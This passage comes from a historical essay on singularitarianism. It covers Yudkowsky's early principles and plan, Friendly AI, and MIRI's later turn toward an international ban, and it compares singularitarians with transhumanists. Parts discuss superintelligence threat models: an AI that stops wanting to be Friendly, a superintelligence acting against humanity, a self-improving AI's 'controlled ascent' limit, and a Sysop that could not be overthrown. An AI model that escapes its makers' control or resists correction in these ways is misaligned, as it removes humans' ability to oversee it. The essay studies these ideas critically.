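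Nonsuppression forbade singularitarians to suppress other people's technologies, including ones they thought would destroy the world. Yudkowsky himself expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials atom by atom, to cause a very short war across the whole planet. He still opposed banning or regulating it, and gave several reasons:

- For everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology there is probably somebody who feels the reverse. If the two sabotage each other, both lose.
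- A law against nanotechnology would prepare the ground for a law against AI.
- He could not be sure that he knew better than the people developing it, and AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.
- A ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.

The rule only forbade starting a fight, so a singularitarian could still oppose a project that had deliberately acted against his own. Yudkowsky also accepted efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons, and objected only to stopping their development.

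### The argument for haste

Most of the case for speed appears under Solidarity, with some support from Nonsuppression. It has four premises:

1. Sooner or later someone will create either a superintelligence or a superweapon.
2. Superintelligence is the safer of the two to have first.
3. Delay costs lives.
4. Bans push the work into worse hands.

To show that one or the other must come, Yudkowsky argued that somebody would build an AI or start altering brains within a thousand years, whatever safeguards were in place. That is plausible, but it is no reason to hurry in the next ten years. He needed the superweapon to be close, and his only support for that was his own forecast that nanotechnology would arrive soon. He also appealed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations. He reasoned that if a species could last indefinitely with minds like ours, one would already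 have filled the universe. But a superintelligence should find it even easier to spread, so the absence of visible civilisations counts at least as much against a successful Singularity. He acknowledged that he could think of no outcome consistent with that absence.

He thought superintelligence safer than a superweapon because intelligence "can have conscience". But it can also lack one, and a superintelligence with bad goals would act without waiting for anyone's order. A weapon does harm when somebody uses it, and by 2000 governments had kept nuclear weapons for half a century without destroying humanity. His whole argument for speed depends on superintelligence being the safer of the two. If the first superintelligence will probably kill everyone, then the fact that someone will eventually build one is a reason to prepare, and building it sooner would not help the people who die each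 day.

The claim about lives was partly personal, because all four of his grandparents were living and he wanted them to survive until the Singularity. But haste would save them only if the machine worked as hoped. If haste made failure more likely, it would endanger them and everyone else.

Whether a ban works depends a lot on how easily people can hide the banned work. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are hard to produce. Nobody in 2000 knew whether building AI would require enormous computers. If it did, projects would be easier to detect and a ban might hold for years, but a ban might fail at once if a programmer could build AI in a basement.

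### The Plan and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for finishing a superhuman AI and said 2005 would be better. He chose these dates as a probable deadline for building it before nanotechnology arrived, not as the most likely dates. He defined success as the existence of at least one being more intelligent than humans, with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as the end of all intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

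The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Yudkowsky thought the work was too large for any one team, so he planned for volunteers to write the core of the program in the open, as volunteers had written Linux. Companies would build an industry on top of it, starting with tools that helped programmers find mistakes in code. A nonprofit institute would employ one or two developers at first, and a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. Finally, the institute would rent supercomputers for what he called the Last Program.

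He hoped that politicians would not notice. If they did, he thought singularitarians should oppose regulation of AI and be ready to evade it if it passed. He could imagine laws inconvenient enough to force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. This plan would have made him one of the people who ignore the law, so it is hard to reconcile with the argument that bans hand technology to such people.

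Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. The institute's creation soon made much of the Plan obsolete. He wrote in a note that he now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had assumed, so a private team could build it without an industry or many volunteers. Parts of the Plan lasted a little longer. The institute began developing Flare, a programming language that the Plan had called for, in July 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

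Other singularitarians had similar expectations, according to Worley's FAQ. Their dates for the Singularity all fell between the time he was writing and about 2030, and the earliest predictions put a sudden takeoff between 2005 and 2010. Most of them agreed that if it had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. He wrote that by 2040 at the latest, computers should be powerful enough to find a suitable AI by brute force, trying one program after another, though he called this a last resort.

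Worley gave the aim as reaching the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". These two goals can conflict, and he thought that such an AI, if built when he was writing, would very probably be stupid, evil or indifferent to people. He reconciled the two goals by saying that the same research brought the Singularity nearer and made it safer. That may be true of safety research, but faster computers and better learning methods can bring the Singularity nearer without making it safer.

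### What a year's delay costs

The figure of 150,000 deaths a day makes it possible to put a price on delay. Over a year it comes to about 55 million deaths. About 6.1 billion people were alive in 2000. Suppose that a successful Singularity would end death at once, and that an unsuccessful one would kill everybody. Launching a year earlier then saves 55 million lives if all goes well. If the hurry also raises the chance of failure by Δp, it costs Δp × 6.1 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

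Δp = 55 million ÷ 6.1 billion ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worth having if it lowers the risk by more than that. Longer delays have to achieve proportionally more.

| Delay | Deaths meanwhile | Reduction in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55 million | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years (from 2005 to 2010) | 274 million | 4.5 percentage points |
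| 20 years (from 2010 to 2030) | 1.1 billion | 18 percentage points |

The calculation overstates the case for haste by assuming that every death would stop immediately and by counting a ninety-year-old's death as equal to a child's. But it also leaves out the danger from nanotechnology, which would strengthen the case. If each year of waiting also carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10 per cent, the delay must lower the risk by about 11 points. Someone as worried about nanotechnology as Yudkowsky was would have had a much stronger reason to hurry than the daily death toll, but that reason depended on a forecast he could not test.

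Worley expected the risk from AI to fall significantly within a few years. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would fall from 50 to 30 per cent in three years. Waiting would then lead to 164 million deaths but save 1.2 billion lives on average. On that forecast nobody should have launched an AI immediately, and Worley did not suggest doing so. He opposed slowing the research. His argument supports starting safety research early much better than it supports launching an AI early.

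Bostrom reached a more extreme answer in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, by counting everyone who could live in the future as well as those already alive. A civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what it might achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. One year's delay would then require a reduction of less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, instead of 0.9 points.

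Counting future people makes the daily deaths almost irrelevant to the choice, but it does not settle whether to wait. Bostrom's reasoning favours whatever makes extinction least likely overall. Someone convinced that nanotechnology would destroy the world in 2015, and that AI could prevent this, should still have raced to build the AI.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's next large work was about how to make the AI safe. It came out in stages, and a draft appeared on 18 April 2001, the day before he revised the Principles.

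In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any method that worked only while the AI was weak or believed something false. He therefore rejected unbreakable rules like those Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. In his view, if an AI no longer wanted to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. He wanted an AI that understood why its programmers had given it their values and could correct their mistakes, including their moral ones.

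He also proposed a safeguard, which he called controlled ascent. If an AI made more than 50,000 improvements to itself without the programmers checking on it, it would stop trying to grow and would call them. If it somehow reached 51,000, it would suspend itself until they arrived. But he wanted the ascent to be fast, so that a project without these precautions could not overtake it.

He also had a new argument against delay. As computers become more powerful, building an AI takes less skill, but making it Friendly takes as much understanding as before. Waiting therefore increases the number of people who can build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. This argument is stronger than any in the Principles, but it depends on the theory of Friendliness making no progress in the meantime. If researchers use the extra years to improve and spread the theory, delay may help.

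The same argument counts against the FAQ's plan for 2040. Yudkowsky thought it was harder for programmers to make an AI Friendly by evolving it through trial and selection than by designing it, and a brute-force search is an extreme form of trial and selection. The searchers would also need a way to tell whether a program was a Friendly AI before running it.

In 2001 he still expected even a hurried project to spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on everything else, so he thought a careful team could keep up with a careless one. He was less confident about a future with so much computing power that evolving an AI worked as well as designing one. He thought humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred, because a single project that cheated would win.

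Yudkowsky's view of government had not changed. He expected legislators to demand rules that sounded absolute and did not work, and he doubted that a court could ever verify that an AI was Friendly. He compared such a law to one ordering programmers to write well-organised code, which would only produce code that looked organised. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had argued in 2000 that "we" should relinquish AI and nanotechnology altogether. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to stop computing worldwide to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test case. His alternative, which he called selective support, was to pick the technology you like and accelerate it.

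He thought that people who could not accept any risk of extinction would choose badly between risks. He imagined them rejecting a plan with a 20 per cent risk of extinction for one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The plan they preferred would lead to extinction about 86 per cent of the time, but he had no evidence that AI was the 20 per cent option.

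### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky first planned to build a superintelligence without Friendly AI, which he added later as a safeguard. In 2008 he wrote posts about his younger self that traced the original plan to a belief that any superintelligence would do what was right. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, sets out the argument he had used in 1997. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility shouldn't affect our choices. We can therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if we don't know what it is. People have failed to discover it, so we should build a superintelligence that can. If the superintelligence then wipes us out, either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right and nobody has grounds to complain.

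The step about meaninglessness is harmless, since a possibility in which every choice is equally good can't favour one of them. Yudkowsky's error comes in a later step, where he assumed that some reasons would move any sufficiently intelligent mind, and that these are what people mean by "right". A mind could reason perfectly, know exactly what people mean by "right", and still care only about making paperclips.

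These are recollections, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he warned that he was unsure of the order of events. The older documents support his account on the main point. In the revised Principles, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and still marked this as "probably true".

That explains why he did not slow down after discovering a possible problem in 2000. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that his strategy until then had been to get any superintelligence by any method. Afterwards he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless and the machine had no true morality to discover. He gave up the open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

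He broke with his earlier view while writing a science fiction story about a device that forces certain outcomes without thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and decided that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. This power does not determine which range. He now saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Under Solidarity he had been willing to die for the creation of something better, but this design would not have created anything better.

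Yudkowsky dated the change to late 2002, though *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts it in 2003. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he said that he had known about the risk for years without feeling that it could really happen. His careful arguments for continuing at full speed had done nothing to make the design safe. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build an AI.

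Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments. He argued that solving Friendliness first would take longer than building a powerful AI, so a cautious group would probably not be first and would have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001. He now answered that Friendliness was not a component to add to an AI, because doing the right thing "is the AI". This also meant abandoning his old estimate that Friendliness would take less than a tenth of the work. But his reply does not show that a cautious group would finish first, and Legg's objection is hard to answer unless someone can slow the other groups down.

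### From haste to prohibition

In 2008 Yudkowsky had no such remedy. He had abandoned haste but still thought his old warnings about regulation were more or less correct. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. He rejected Nonsuppression much later than he rejected speed. By 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wanted countries to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs.

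The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, made the same change. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it said it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, but that people can still prevent its creation.

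That November, members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but leave people free to use present, safe applications. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone, anywhere built superhuman AI by present methods. The institute's technical governance page says its current focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. In describing itself, the institute concedes that its earlier efforts failed and that the leading companies are on course to build superhuman AI before anyone has solved the safety problem.

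Set against the commitments of 2000, the record is mixed.

| Commitment around 2000 | Later position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence matters more than anything else that technology will bring. | MIRI calls its invention the most important event of the century. | Kept |
| People should act to influence it. | They should act to prevent it for now. | Kept, with the opposite aim |
| Everyone will share the same fate. | If anyone builds it by present methods, everyone dies. | Kept, with a worse forecast |
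| Apotheosis: it could give everyone endless growth. | The proposed treaty opposes only "premature" superintelligence. | Possible, but postponed |
| Solidarity: survival depends on creating it quickly. | Survival depends on not creating it yet. | Reversed |
| Intelligence: a smarter mind is the best guide to what is right. | A smarter mind may pursue any goal. | Reversed |
| Independence: nobody needs permission or leaders. | Governments must agree on limits and enforce them. | Reversed in practice |
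| Nonsuppression: don't suppress technologies by force. | States should prohibit superintelligence. | Reversed |

Yudkowsky's position on Intelligence has changed so completely that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats him as the model of what Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence". His position on Apotheosis is harder to judge. He replaced his 2002 essay on fun with a longer series on the same subject, so he was still interested in a good future after he lost confidence in reaching it quickly. A treaty that lasts until AI development can proceed safely would also allow superintelligence eventually.

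The old premise about worse hands is still the main difficulty for MIRI's present policy. MIRI answers that a ban must be international, and in October 2026 it updated a memo collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures to show that China wants to cooperate on governing AI. These statements are evidence that negotiations are possible, but much weaker evidence that China, or any other country, would accept inspections and stop. If some countries signed and others carried on, the result would be close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2001.

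## How singularitarians differed from other transhumanists

By the early 2000s singularitarians had their own definition, institute and plan, but most had come to the subject through transhumanism. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley described them as "an outgrowth of the Transhumanist community, but more on technological than philosophical grounds". He counted the Extropians as another outgrowth. He wrote that singularitarians differed from other futurists because they worked only on technologies that would lead to the Singularity.

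He did not explain what he meant by technological grounds, but he probably meant that the Extropians had added principles about politics and how to live to transhumanism, while singularitarians had added a prediction about which technology mattered most. He saw so little difference in outlook that he advised newcomers to read the Transhumanist FAQ first. He also left out most questions people asked about singularitarians, because they were really questions about transhumanists. His description fits his own FAQ better than Yudkowsky's Principles, which required singularitarians to share the fate of the rest of humanity, a commitment about how to behave that doesn't follow from any prediction about technology.

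### One event or many improvements

More's *The Extropian Principles* (copyright 1998, though Hughes dates this version to 2000) lists "perpetual progress" first among seven principles. More wanted people to keep gaining intelligence, wisdom and years of life without ever reaching a final state, and he rejected utopias as static. Worley, by contrast, wrote that singularitarians expected the Singularity to come "about as close to Utopia as possible".

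The word "utopia" exaggerates the disagreement. Yudkowsky's Apotheosis was endless growth for every human being, which More could hardly have objected to. They differed over how people would achieve it. More thought progress had already begun, and that anyone could take part by learning faster, looking after their health, or trying drugs that might sharpen the mind. Singularitarians thought nearly all the improvement worth having would come after a single event.

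This affected what each side worked on. Max More listed fifteen technologies that he expected to speed up the transformation of human life, with artificial intelligence tenth, between electronic communications and neuroscience. The order probably means nothing, but he didn't suggest that any of the fifteen should come before the others.

Yudkowsky ranked technologies in *Major Technologies*, a message of January 1999. He named three major ones: nanotechnology, "neurohacking" (altering the brain to raise intelligence), and collaborative filtering (software that makes recommendations by comparing people's tastes). He called a seed AI "our best hope". He thought humanity was most likely to be killed by self-copying nanomachines that ate everything, or by a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected the outcome to be settled by about 2025, or at the earliest 2005 and at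 the latest 2040.

Yudkowsky thought the enhancement of human brains might come fast enough to be decisive, but he judged it, like everything else, by whether it would affect how the race ended. An Extropian would have considered a drug that gave people ten more healthy years a triumph, but it would not have been among Yudkowsky's priorities.

The two movements also needed different recruits. According to Hughes, the World Transhumanist Association had signed up 1,500 "basic members" by early 2002 and was organising local groups in two dozen cities. Worley wrote that singularitarians had no interest in spreading their ideas to everyone and were looking for people who could help. He hoped some reader would go on to help write the seed AI.

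### Who changes, and who decides

More wrote that extropians "focus primarily on self-transformation rather than trying to change others". They would influence other people only by example and argument, and each person would decide "in what ways to change or to stay the same". The Transhumanist Declaration likewise claimed a right to enhancement for those who wanted it.

Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to reach everyone at once, whatever they had decided, but he wrote that a Friendly AI might respect the wishes of every human being, and of every sentient mind. Worley offered similar comfort to readers frightened by the idea. He urged them to help make the work safe rather than obstruct it, so that they could go on living "Singularity free" while others transcended.

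Both sides promised individuals a choice, but at different stages. An Extropian could accept or refuse each treatment as it became available. Under the singularitarian plan, people could choose only after the superintelligence was built, and only if its makers had designed it well. Worley's frightened reader could decline to become superhuman, but she would still have to live in a world the superintelligence had transformed.

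Gradual enhancement has a milder form of the same problem. In the 1998 debate that Hanson ran on Vinge's concept, Anders Sandberg accepted that a technology which gives its first users an advantage also makes them more likely to get the next one early. People who refuse several such technologies in a row may no longer be able to compete for work. Sandberg thought technologies were spreading fast enough to keep such gaps small, citing mobile phones. Swedes had called them "the yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one.

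### "It doesn't get much more apolitical than that"

In January 2002 Hughes told Yudkowsky that he had left the Singularity Institute out of his survey of transhumanist politics because he had found no political viewpoint in its work comparable to those in the Extropian Principles or the WTA's founding documents. Yudkowsky agreed that there was none. He replied that human politics was "a temporary means to a transhuman end" and that transhumans would decide for themselves how to organise their society, a view he said could hardly be more apolitical.

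Other transhumanists expected politics to matter for a long time. Max More thought that Extropians could not pursue their goals under a theocracy or a dictatorship, and he wanted power decentralised. The Declaration called for public forums and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. The WTA's FAQ, written by Bostrom and his collaborators, went further, as Hughes points out. It suggested that stable democratic constitutions and transnational law could help to protect ordinary humans from posthumans. In 2001 the Extropians announced a political action group to defend new technologies against their opponents, though Hughes doubted that it amounted to more than a press release.

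Yudkowsky's claim is true in the sense he intended, because the Institute took no side between left and right and its supporters could vote as they liked. This was unusual on the Extropians' list, where only 7 per cent of the participants who answered the poll of early 2002 called themselves apolitical. Hughes gives the figure in a note to *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), a fuller version of his essay.

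In a broader sense the claim is wrong, because a small group that means to create a superintelligence without asking anyone's permission is making an enormous political decision. Worley even described something like a government for afterwards, in which a "Sysop" would stop a selfish AI from taking all the matter in the universe, including other people, for its own use. Singularitarians used this term, short for "system operator", for a superintelligence that would administer the physical world much as an operator runs a shared computer.

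This is hard to reconcile with More's opposition to "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", and with his view that no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to control it. A singularitarian could reply that the limits of human planners need not apply to a superintelligence, and that if the Sysop used force only to stop people harming one another, it would be doing what many libertarians think a state is for. But unlike a state, the Sysop could not be overthrown if it exceeded its powers.

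### Self-interest

Yudkowsky deliberately avoided criticising the selfishness on which some transhumanists based their ethics. He described it as a formal selfishness that allowed people to be charitable because they enjoyed it. But he thought "technocapitalist" philosophies had overreacted to the disaster of Communism.

Self-interest separated the two groups less reliably than goals or politics did. Yudkowsky accepted selfish people as singularitarians so long as they would share the common fate, and many transhumanists were not selfish. Max More wrote that self-transformation did not mean self-absorption and that Extropians should act for mutual benefit. The Declaration supported the well-being of all sentient beings. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) argued that transhumanism had at least as much in common with the utilitarian John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche, because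 of its concern for individual liberty and everyone's welfare.

Singularitarianism gave selfish people less reason to take part than other transhumanist projects did. Someone who pays to have himself frozen after death, or who takes a drug that slows ageing, gets the benefit himself. Yudkowsky thought a Singularity would benefit everybody, including those who did nothing to bring it about. If a donation raises the chance of a good Singularity by one in a million, a selfish donor improves his own prospects by only that much, and could probably have gained more by spending the money on his health. An altruist who counts the six billion people alive at the time saves about 6,000 lives on average. The definition of "singularitarian" didn't require altruism, but a person without any would seldom have had a good reason to do the work.

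### The argument for superintelligence first

Singularitarians argued from the transhumanists' own goals that work on superintelligence should come first. They believed that people would be able to build a superintelligence within a few decades at most, and that it could then cure ageing and disease, and raise human intelligence, much faster than people could by themselves. They also believed that what people did now could change when it arrived and how well it turned out. An hour spent on superintelligence would therefore do more for the other goals than an hour spent on them directly. Worley concluded that other advances could wait until after the Singularity, when development would be rapid, unless the Singularity had made them pointless.

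More was the most useful critic on timing, because he too wanted superhuman intelligence and thought it likely. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an interview published on 26 February 2002, he said only that it would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He accepted that computers would match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately. He also thought forecasters ignored economic, political and psychological obstacles. For example, businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity responded only in the mid-1990s, once companies had reorganised themselves around the machines.

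More was right about the nearest dates. Nobody built a superintelligence between 2005 and 2010, when the boldest singularitarians expected a sudden takeoff. The later dates, around 2030, have held up much better. More also thought it fairly likely that people would achieve "superlongevity" before superintelligence. That expectation has not held up, because AI has advanced much further since 2002 than the treatment of ageing.

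More agreed with the singularitarians that effort mattered. He didn't think a posthuman future was inevitable, because a biological war could destroy humanity or a culture could turn against change. Reaching it, he said, would take hard work, intelligence and some luck. Kurzweil disagreed with him in the same interview. He said that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends, and that ethical or legal obstacles were like stones in a river, which flows around them. If he is right, activists can do little about when superintelligence arrives, though they might still affect how safe it is. Kurzweil accepted that technology could go badly wrong.

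### More's "surge"

The premise More disputed most was that a superintelligence would quickly deliver everything else. In the interview, he distinguished three meanings of "singularity". The first was a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The second, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, was a runaway development of intelligent machines in which humans had no guaranteed place. The third, which he expected himself, was a "surge", a fast but continuous passage from human to posthuman life in which different people could be at different stages at the same time. He thought it would probably come from networks of people and computers, or from increasingly close links between the two, and that biological enhancement would help in the early stages.

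His reasons date from his contribution to Hanson's 1998 debate. He had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he saw no reason why they would then quickly surpass it. Humans already had that level of intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Running a mind faster would not make it smarter, he argued, and Vinge himself had said that a dog that thought very fast would still be unable to play chess. Even a real superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and get the cooperation of other people and companies, most of which would work at their usual speed.

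Worley's account of the Singularity shows where this objection applies. In his story, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as the one it runs on. It moves to the new processor and designs another that is twice as fast again, in half the time, and so on. If the first design takes a time T, the total time for n doublings is

T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds 2T. If T is a year, speed goes to infinity within two years.

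Now suppose each round also includes a delay c for making and testing the chip, which faster thinking does not shorten. The total becomes 2T(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nc. The figures below are invented and use one year for T and six months for c.

| Speed reached | Doublings | Time with no fixed delay | Time with a six-month delay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 32 times | 5 | 1.9 years | 4.4 years |
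| 1,024 times | 10 | 2.0 years | 7.0 years |
| About 1 million times | 20 | 2.0 years | 12.0 years |

With the delay, speed never becomes infinite. After the first few rounds, it doubles about every six months, roughly four times the pace of Moore's law. That would transform the world very quickly by any historical standard, and it is close to what More meant by a surge.

The outcome depends on whether the delay stays fixed. If the AI could also halve the delay in every round, the total would again have a limit, this time of three years. Worley assumed that nanotechnology would help at this step, since machines that build things atom by atom might produce a new chip almost at once. In 1998, More had allowed for this possibility, writing that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came before the superintelligence. So the two sides disagreed more about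 manufacturing than about intelligence, and in 2002 nobody knew how soon nanotechnology would arrive.

More's point about human scientists is weaker, because people cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own brains. An AI as capable as one good researcher could be copied thousands of times, and the copies could test changes to their own code. More granted that millions of fast minds working together would produce swift improvements, but denied that these would be a sudden break with the past.

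Bostrom, in the same debate, thought that either superintelligence or mature nanotechnology would soon lead to the other. Nanotechnology would provide enormous computing power, and a superintelligence could work out how to build nanotechnology. This suggests that a transhumanist could work on either one first. But he did not think nanotechnology alone would cause a singularity, because human engineers would need years to design complicated machines and medical instruments for it to build. On that view, a shortage of intelligence limits all other progress, as the singularitarians said.

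More's objections concern only how fast a superintelligence could act, so answering them would not show that it would want to cure anybody. Singularitarians needed a separate argument, about Friendly AI, for expecting it to act well.

### Could everything else wait?

Suppose a biologist could have a treatment for ageing ready in 2025, but there is a probability p that a friendly superintelligence arrives first and makes her work unnecessary. The expected value of her research is then 1 − p times what it would otherwise have been. A confident singularitarian in 2000 might have put p at 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the value. An estimate of 0.3, which is nearer to More's view, leaves 70 per cent. Nobody could have justified putting p close to 1, so her work was worth doing.

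Singularitarians argued more convincingly that one more person could make a much larger difference in AI safety than in disease research, because thousands of scientists were already studying disease and only a handful were studying how to make a superintelligence safe. This is a good reason for some people to change fields, but not for everyone, especially since an experienced biologist may be a poor programmer.

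People who wait for the Singularity also risk dying before it arrives. Robert Bradbury, who had spent a lot of time studying the causes of death that would remain without ageing, raised this worry in February 2002. By his figures, if people did not age, the falling American accident rate could raise life expectancy from about 2,000 years to 6,000. He wondered whether people on the list were assuming that "NanoSantas", the Sysop or the Singularity would arrive so soon that they need not prepare for anything else, though he admitted that he had done no survey.

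More reported something similar nine days later. He said he knew a distressing number of advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before it killed them. He called people who relied on others to bring about the Singularity "Passive Singularitarians". As Yudkowsky used the word, a passive person could not be a singularitarian. But an energetic AI programmer could also neglect his health if he believed that everything else could wait.

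### What the 2002 poll shows

Expecting a sudden upheaval does not seem to have set singularitarians apart from other transhumanists, since the expectation was common on the Extropians' list. A poll of the list in February and March 2002 asked people to date the "next major breakthrough or shakeup" that would radically change humanity's future. According to Hughes, the average answer was 2017. Only 21 per cent chose the alternative, "no such event, just equal acceleration across all areas".

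If everybody else expected an upheaval, that is nearly four respondents in five. They can't all have been singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense, because in his exchange with Hughes that January he had described people interested in the Singularity as "an entirely separate subsector of transhumanism", which implies a much smaller share. Most of the respondents expected something drastic within their lifetimes but were not organising their lives around causing it. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message sent that June, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished between people with an idea and "people with a cause".

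The poll is much worse evidence for what the Extropians expected. The question does not mention superhuman intelligence. A "shakeup" could be a world war, and the "next" breakthrough could come well before any Singularity. Hughes treats those who expected an event as believers in the Singularity, but he also reports that the causes they favoured for it included a medical breakthrough as well as computing, AI and nanotechnology. A cure for ageing would reshape the future of humanity without making people more intelligent.

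The date supports this doubt. When Hibbert and colleagues wrote the Extropians' FAQ a few years earlier, the most common guess for the Singularity was 2035. It seems more likely that many respondents in 2002 were giving a date for some event before the Singularity than that the list's members had become far more impatient.

An average also reveals little about how the answers were spread. The average is 2017 if ten people all say 2017, but also if nine say 2010 and one says 2080. Hughes gives neither the median nor the number of people who replied, and he does not separate singularitarians from the rest. Many singularitarians used the same list, so some of their answers must be in the total.

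It is unclear how More would have answered. He expected a historically brief transformation of human life, which sounds like a shakeup, but he expected it to come from accelerating progress in many fields at once, which sounds like the alternative. People who agreed with him could have chosen either answer.

In 2009 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded, asked its readers to choose from a set of predictions. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reports that only 6 per cent chose the statement that a technological singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century". This poll came seven years after Hughes's and had different respondents. Its wording also mattered, because "certain" would probably put off careful respondents. The Institute conceded that the poll did not measure how many readers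 agreed with each statement. The result therefore doesn't show that transhumanists had lost interest in the Singularity, just as Hughes's figures don't show that four-fifths of Extropians believed in it.

### Did a singularitarian have to be a transhumanist?

A biologist who works on ageing and expects a Singularity in 2030 is clearly a transhumanist, because she is trying to help people overcome a human limit. Her forecast does not make her a singularitarian under Yudkowsky's definition, since her work is not aimed at creating greater-than-human intelligence. If she also gives money to the Singularity Institute, she moves some way up his scale of activism. If she studies ageing because she wants AI researchers to live long enough to finish their work, she may be close to being a singularitarian. Worley would still have hesitated to call her one, because he said that singularitarians worked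 only on technologies that led to the Singularity.

More himself is harder to classify. He thought superhuman intelligence was desirable, called it a central driver of the change he hoped for, and had spent more than a decade promoting that change. Yudkowsky's definition was broad enough to include people who used "Singularity" to mean only a drastic change from accelerating technology. More qualifies under that wording, and Worley's use of the word "only" is all that excludes him. In practice, neither side counted him as a singularitarian. Unlike the singularitarians, he did not believe that one project should come before all the others, but the Principles never made that belief part of the definition.

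A programmer who works on a seed AI but has no wish to live longer or become smarter can still be a singularitarian. He meets all four definitional principles if he wants greater-than-human intelligence to exist, works for it, does so by technological means, and accepts for himself whatever happens to everybody else.

A singularitarian who does not want to be enhanced may still be a transhumanist, depending on what he thinks other people should do. The Transhumanist Declaration defended enhancement for those who wished it, and he can support that right without using it. But if he thinks that human beings ought to remain as they are, and wants a superintelligence to look after them in that condition, he is a singularitarian who rejects transhumanism.

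Every singularitarian in 2002 may also have been a transhumanist. Worley called singularitarians part of the larger group of transhumanists, and Yudkowsky often wrote as a transhumanist himself. On Christmas Day 2001, for example, he thanked members of the Extropians' list for affirming that transhumanism encourages people to see themselves as citizens of the Solar System, whatever their region or ethnicity. But the definition of "singularitarian" didn't require someone to be a transhumanist. In the Principles, Yudkowsky addressed readers who had gone "directly to Singularitarianism without stopping off at transhumanism". He said that singularitarians had inherited their love of "really cool technology" from the transhumanists, but that somebody bored by technology could still be a full singularitarian.

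The strangest case is someone who expects a superintelligence to exterminate humanity, herself included, but wants it built because something better will follow. She counts as a singularitarian under Yudkowsky's rules. Most transhumanists would have disowned her, since they wanted human beings themselves to become more than human. Yet she might meet More's definition, in which transhumanists seek the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, because More did not specify that any humans had to survive. He did require "life-promoting principles and values", and she would have some trouble showing that hers qualify.

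## Kurzweil's singularitarian and other later senses

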